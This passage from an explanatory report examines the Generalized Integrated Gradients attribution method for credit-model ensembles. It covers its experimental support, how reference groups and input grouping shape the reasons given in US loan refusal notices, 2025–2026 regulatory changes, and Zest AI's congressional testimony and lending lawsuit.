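In a test on home-equity credit data, Chen and colleagues fed a tree-based fraud score and a neural-network credit score into a tree-based bank model. GIG generally can't explain this chain, because the bank model splits on a neural network's score. They used G-DeepSHAP and sampling methods to explain the predictions for 1,000 applicants, with 100 reference cases each. They then replaced the five inputs that had the largest positive or negative attributions and measured how far the prediction moved. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best sampling methods and several orders of magnitude faster. It also lets each company do its part of the calculation without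 sharing its model.

Chen and colleagues didn't compare G-DeepSHAP with GIG in these tests. They concede that G-DeepSHAP isn't guaranteed to satisfy the usual axioms, and suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions. That is a point in GIG's favor for lenders whose ensembles it covers.

### What the experiments measured

The simplest experiment in the GIG paper used 20,000 points in two crescent shapes, known as the moons dataset. Merrill and colleagues added a third input and trained three XGBoost models, each with 25 trees. GIG gave the added input no credit in the model where it was pure noise, some credit where it was half noise and half the correct answer, and all the credit where it was the correct answer. This is a useful check for programming errors, but many attribution methods would pass it, and they tested only GIG.

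The GIG paper compares GIG with TreeExplainer on points from two overlapping ovals, using an XGBoost model with 50 trees. GIG's attributions formed three groups, for the upper oval, the lower oval and the overlap, and matched these regions more closely than TreeExplainer's did. But an attribution method is supposed to explain the model's score, and groups that match the regions don't show that GIG divided the score correctly among the input features.

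The most relevant experiment used a public dataset on forest cover. It combined a tree model and a neural network in four ensembles, two linear and two neural. The paper reports attributions for two of the four. Converting a score to a rank changed the order of the inputs by importance. For the neural network, vertical distance to water moved from ninth place to fifth. This supports the argument that a lender should explain the score it actually uses.

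The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The paper lists attributions for the neural network twice, once beside the tree model and once beside the network's own converted score, and the lists are very different:

| Input | Beside the tree model | Beside the converted score |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance to fire points | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Elevation | Not in the top 15 | 0.755 |
| Horizontal distance to roadways | 0.232 | 0.562 |
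| Soil type 12 | 0.246 | 0.168 |

One list may show signed averages and the other averages of absolute values, or they may compare different cases. The authors don't say.

Budzik later applied GIG to the company's six-model ensemble for auto loans. The most important input was the proportion of income sources that were current, at 0.046, followed by the number of full-time jobs, at 0.028. Of the twelve inputs listed, seven concern income or employment and four concern bankruptcy. The list looks plausible for a loan model, and it shows that GIG could produce an answer for a real ensemble. But Budzik gives no error figure and no results from another method, so readers can't judge whether the answer was accurate.

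A ZestFinance slide from August 2019 gives error figures of 0.1% for ZAML and 7.7% for LIME on a problem with two inputs. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the scores of similar cases, so it isn't designed to divide the difference between two particular scores among the inputs. A lower error than LIME's on two inputs is weak evidence of how GIG compares with SHAP on 1,100. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) presents a newer company experiment as confirmation that the company's explanations are accurate.

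The GIG paper doesn't report running times or how closely the attributions add up to the change in score, and it doesn't compare GIG with another method on a mixed ensemble. A fair test could use an ensemble with about ten inputs, where exact Baseline Shapley values are easy to calculate, and count how often GIG and Baseline Shapley give different main reasons.

### TreeIG and other later work

Hentschel's TreeIG method (June 2026) provides the best outside support for GIG's treatment of jumps. It uses the same rule for models made only of trees. Hentschel derives the rule by treating a jump as an infinitely steep slope over an infinitely short distance, so that the integral across it equals the size of the jump, and credits the 2019 paper with the same observation in a footnote.

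Hentschel also tested TreeIG by training boosted trees on a smooth function of two inputs, for which IG has an exact formula. With five single-split trees, TreeIG's attributions had correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 with the exact ones. With 200 trees of depth 4, both correlations were 0.99. So the jump rule approaches ordinary IG as the trees approach a smooth function, which a true extension of IG should do.

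On data for 2,930 houses, TreeIG and TreeSHAP ranked the inputs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The choice between them may therefore matter little for describing a whole model, though individual explanations could still differ. Hentschel lists run times of 0.0082 seconds for TreeIG, 0.033 seconds for TreeSHAP, and 2,764 seconds for slope-based IG, which used 1,000 points and covered only 100 of the houses. Hentschel also writes that the slope-based method takes roughly 2,700 times as long as TreeIG, but the listed times imply a factor of more than 300,000, so at least one figure is wrong.

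TreeIG also has a version that doesn't read the trees, which is useful for checking an implementation. It scores many points along the line and finds the intervals where the score changes. Within each of these intervals, it moves one input at a time to find which one causes the jump. If two thresholds fall in the same interval, the user must divide it more finely.

The GIG paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. The manuscript lists its editor as "TBD", Chen and colleagues cited it as a preprint in 2022, and Hentschel still cited it as a working paper in 2026. Chen and colleagues took the term "lift" from the GIG paper.

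Searches for the method may also turn up an unrelated one with the same name. *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, by Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, cites the 2019 paper but uses "generalized integrated gradients" for the average slope of a neural network over a region of possible inputs. They developed their method for image models, and it would assign zero to every input of a decision tree.

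## Using the explanations in refusal notices and model reviews

A GIG explanation of a large model can contain hundreds of attributions, but a refusal notice gives only a few reasons. To produce those reasons, a lender has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, combine related inputs, and put the largest attributions into words. These choices can change the stated reasons even when the attribution method stays the same. Lenders can also use attributions to review whole models and to look for discrimination. US rules in both areas changed in 2026.

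### What a refusal notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or to tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant missed a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

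The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, published two circulars on how this duty applies to algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the main point of the 2022 circular is that a lender can't excuse a poor notice by arguing that its technology is too complicated to understand. The 2023 circular dealt with the sample forms that many lenders copy. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

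The withdrawal left the regulation itself in place. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in its *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB's notice doesn't question the content of the guidance it withdrew. The bureau's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices among its topics. A May 2026 rule dropped refusal reasons from the data that lenders must report to the government on small-business loans, but that change doesn't apply to notices to applicants.

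### How the reference group can change the reasons

Suppose a model calculates risk as

risk = 0.10 × late payments + 0.50 × credit utilization

Credit utilization is the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using. An applicant with three late payments and 90% utilization has a risk of 0.75. Here is the explanation against two different reference points:

| Reference point | Its risk | To late payments | To utilization | First reason |
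|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, 50% utilization | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Late payments |
| Two late payments, 40% utilization | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Utilization |

The model adds its two inputs, so IG, GIG and Baseline Shapley all give these amounts. A better attribution method can't determine which reason should come first.

In this example, the choice of reference point determines the first reason. Merrill and colleagues write that GIG involves "no free parameters or arbitrary choices", but that is true only after someone has chosen the reference point. They say in the same sentence that the result depends partly on "the data points under study", which include the reference point.

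For scoring systems, the commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare a refused applicant with applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or with all applicants. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. The commentary is written for systems that award points for each factor, but a lender could compare attributions in the same way. Comparing with applicants who barely passed seems better for explaining a refusal, because it shows what separated the applicant from approval. A comparison with all approved applicants includes people with excellent credit, whose strengths the applicant may not have needed.

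Whichever group the lender chooses, it should compare the applicant with each member and average the attributions. Comparing the applicant with one average person can give a different answer. Suppose a tree adds 0.2 to the risk of anyone with three or more late payments, and the applicant has three. Half the reference group has none and half has four. The tree contributes 0.2 when the applicant is compared with a member who has none and nothing when compared with a member who has four, for an average of 0.1. A single comparison with a person who has the group's average of two late payments would attribute the full 0.2.

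### Hentschel's proposal

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, proposes a rule for choosing the reference group. The rule starts from a neutral prediction, the one a model would make with no information about the case. For a model that predicts a number, this is the average outcome. The reference group consists of real cases that the model scores close to neutral, each with a weight proportional to

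exp(−½ × (gap / τ)²)

The gap is the difference between the case's prediction and the neutral one, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows. Hentschel sets τ at a low percentile of the sizes of the gaps, such as the fifth. A final adjustment makes the weighted average prediction exactly equal to the neutral one. The attributions then add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the neutral one.

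In a simulation with two inputs, drawing reference cases from the whole population would take nearly four times as many cases to reach the same precision. The choice of reference cases mattered less for a nearly linear model of house prices, where all the reasonable choices gave broadly similar results.

A refused applicant, however, wants to know why the lender didn't approve the loan, not why the score differs from average. Hentschel therefore suggests accepted applications as the natural reference for a refusal. A lender could also keep the weighting formula and replace the neutral prediction with the approval cutoff. The attributions would then add up to the amount by which the applicant fell short, and the reference group would resemble the applicants described in the commentary who barely passed.

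For classification models, Hentschel explains the raw output rather than the probability, so a lender that decides by rank would have to apply the method to ranks instead. An auditor may also want to see one reference case rather than a weighted group of them. Hentschel offers the neutral case closest to the average of all inputs, but warns that it may not resemble any real person.

### From attributions to stated reasons

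Suppose a lender approves the safest 60% of applicants, so an applicant must rank above 40%. One applicant ranks at 22%. The lender compares this person with applicants just above the cutoff, whose average rank is 42%. The explanation must therefore divide a shortfall of 20 percentage points:

| Group of inputs | Attributions | Total | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −4 for the past six months, −5 for the past two years | −9 | Late payments on credit accounts |
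| Use of credit | −7 for all cards together, −1 for the fullest card | −8 | Balances too high compared with credit limits |
| Length of history | −6 | −6 | Credit history too short |
| Income | +3 | +3 | None, because it helped the applicant |

The lender calculates these amounts in score space and includes the conversion to ranks in the function that GIG explains. It then adds up the attributions in each group, discards the groups that helped the applicant, and ranks the rest.

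Without grouping, overall card use would come first at −7 and length of history second at −6. Late payments come first only when the lender combines the two inputs that measure them. Grouping makes sense because a lender could otherwise push a reason down the list by splitting it among many similar inputs. But groups can be too broad. If the lender put late payments in the same group as a long record of on-time payments worth +10, the group's total would be +1 and late payments would disappear from the notice. To avoid this, a lender should fix its groups before it looks at individual applicants and check each group for large amounts with opposite signs.

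The reasons in a refusal notice have to match the ones the model used. Under the commentary, a lender can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if the form doesn't list the real one. The lender must give the true reason, such as the age of a car, even when its connection with credit risk may be unclear to the applicant.

Before sending the notice, the lender can change the inputs behind the stated reasons to values typical of the reference group and rerun the model. If the score barely changes, something is probably wrong with the attributions or the grouping.

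### Reviewing and monitoring models

Model risk management is a bank's system for keeping its models reliable. The bank documents how each model works, has it tested by people who didn't build it, and monitors it in use.

For the documentation, a lender can average each input's attributions over many applicants. It should ignore their signs, because otherwise an input that adds five points for half the applicants and subtracts five for the other half would seem to have no effect. Hentschel warns that these averages tend to be too high if each attribution comes from a small random sample of reference cases.

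An independent tester can check that the attributions sum correctly, then repeat the explanations with a second reasonable reference group and count how many applicants get a different first reason. A high count would mean that many notices depend on the choice of reference group, which the lender needs to justify.

Attributions can also give early warning of problems after a model goes into use. If a credit bureau starts leaving a field blank, the average attribution of that input may shift within days, long before any borrower defaults. Tracking attributions complements tools such as ZAML Monitor, which looked for unusual applications rather than changes in how the model scored them.

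On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management for banks. Douglas Merrill had told Congress in 2019 that the 2011 guidance didn't directly address machine learning. The Federal Reserve expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, which would include an ensemble of trees and neural networks.

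The model risk guidance is not binding. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three agencies, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The agencies also don't supervise credit unions, which are among Zest AI's customers. The duty to give applicants accurate reasons may therefore be a stronger incentive for many smaller lenders to test explanations than the guidance is.

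### Using attributions to look for discrimination

Attributions can help show why a model scores one group lower than another. If a lender compares every applicant in one group with every applicant in the other and averages each input's attributions, those averages add up to the difference between the groups' average scores. The lender can then see which inputs contribute most to the gap.

An explanation of how inputs affect the score doesn't show whether they are standing in for race, as mileage and state did in Merrill's used-car example. To find that out, a lender has to test whether the inputs predict race.

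ZAML Fair was meant to reduce gaps by changing the model. In a 2019 example, ZestFinance cut the importance of the credit score in a model from 32% to 22%. That alone doesn't show that the model's decisions became fairer, because inputs such as late payments carry much of the same information. A lender would also need to compare approval rates and accuracy before and after the change.

The legal reason for this work has weakened. In a final rule published on 22 April 2026, the CFPB stated that ECOA doesn't allow claims based on disparate impact, which is the harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to a protected group. The rule also removed the test for disparate impact from Regulation B. It took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

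The law firm Husch Blackwell writes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the bureau had never taken this position before and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. The rule interprets only ECOA. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims.

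### Reception in Congress

At the June 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Financial Services, Douglas Merrill said that most methods for explaining machine-learning models don't work, but that ZestFinance's made them "truly transparent". He called for audits and for rules on what is acceptable, set before anyone builds a model.

Merrill's account of the technical problem was wrong, though. Merrill told the committee that comparing all pairs of 100 inputs would take more computations than there are atoms in the universe, but there are only 4,950 pairs. The claim would be true of the orders in which 100 inputs can be added, which the Shapley formula averages over. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ such orders, while a common estimate of the number of atoms is 10⁸⁰.

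The other witnesses were more concerned with data and oversight than with attribution methods. Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution described people losing access to credit because of profiles built from their web browsing and social media, and wanted stronger civil rights laws and audits of algorithms. Bonnie Buchanan of the University of Surrey warned that many AI techniques had never been through a financial crisis, and argued that a home lender should look at repayment history rather than subway fares. Jesse McWaters of the World Economic Forum pointed out that a few suppliers of AI could become central to many financial institutions and create new risks for the whole system.

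Some of these concerns applied directly to ZestFinance, which in 2017 had promoted signals such as how an applicant moved around a lender's website. By July 2024 the company was more cautious. Its chief executive, de Vere, told the committee that collecting more data than necessary harms consumers, because the extra signals can introduce bias and may improve accuracy only slightly. De Vere also said that if lenders had used the company's technology in the Great Recession, their predictions of defaults on consumer loans would have been 34% more accurate. That claim partly answers Buchanan's point, but no lender used the technology during that crisis, and de Vere didn't explain the calculation in the testimony.

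De Vere described the company's models as "explainable, locked, and documented" and cited FinRegLab's research as support. FinRegLab had studied explanation tools from several vendors, including Zest AI, and found that some could reliably identify the inputs behind a refusal but that none was best for every purpose. De Vere summarized the outside research as finding Zest AI's approach "highly predictive and resilient", but gave no results for the company's explanation tool. The general finding supports the use of such tools, but it doesn't show that Zest AI's was one of the reliable ones or that it used GIG.

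### The Freddie Mac test and the lending lawsuit

In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, was testing ZestFinance's software. Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, criticized the test in *Freddie Mac Using Shady AI Company for Mortgage Loans* (The American Prospect, 2019). Moran cited a class action alleging that ZestFinance had used a tribal company, BlueChip Financial, to avoid state limits on interest rates. Moran wrote that the loans carried rates as high as 490%, and that one borrower's $400 loan cost $1,116.23. Moran called for a congressional hearing and for Merrill to defend the company's models "again and more clearly".

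The defendants settled in February 2020 and denied wrongdoing. Under the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020), ZestFinance agreed to pay $18 million and BlueChip $500,000. BlueChip also agreed to cancel the outstanding balances on loans it still owned. The settlement covered about 366,000 borrowers, so the money came to roughly $50 each before legal costs. The court gave final approval on 9 July 2020, according to Top Class Actions (2020).

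The lawsuit concerned loans, not underwriting software for other lenders, and it is not evidence of whether GIG's attributions are accurate. It is still relevant to a lender choosing a supplier, because a bank that relies on another company's explanations also has to judge that company.

### Whether Zest AI still uses GIG

It is unclear whether Zest AI still uses GIG. De Vere told Congress that the company had obtained more than 50 patents, approved or pending, since 2019, but didn't say which method it uses to explain its models. Even a patent on GIG would not show that the company still uses it. A lender that buys a Zest AI model should ask which attribution method produces the reasons, which reference group that method uses, and how it groups the inputs.
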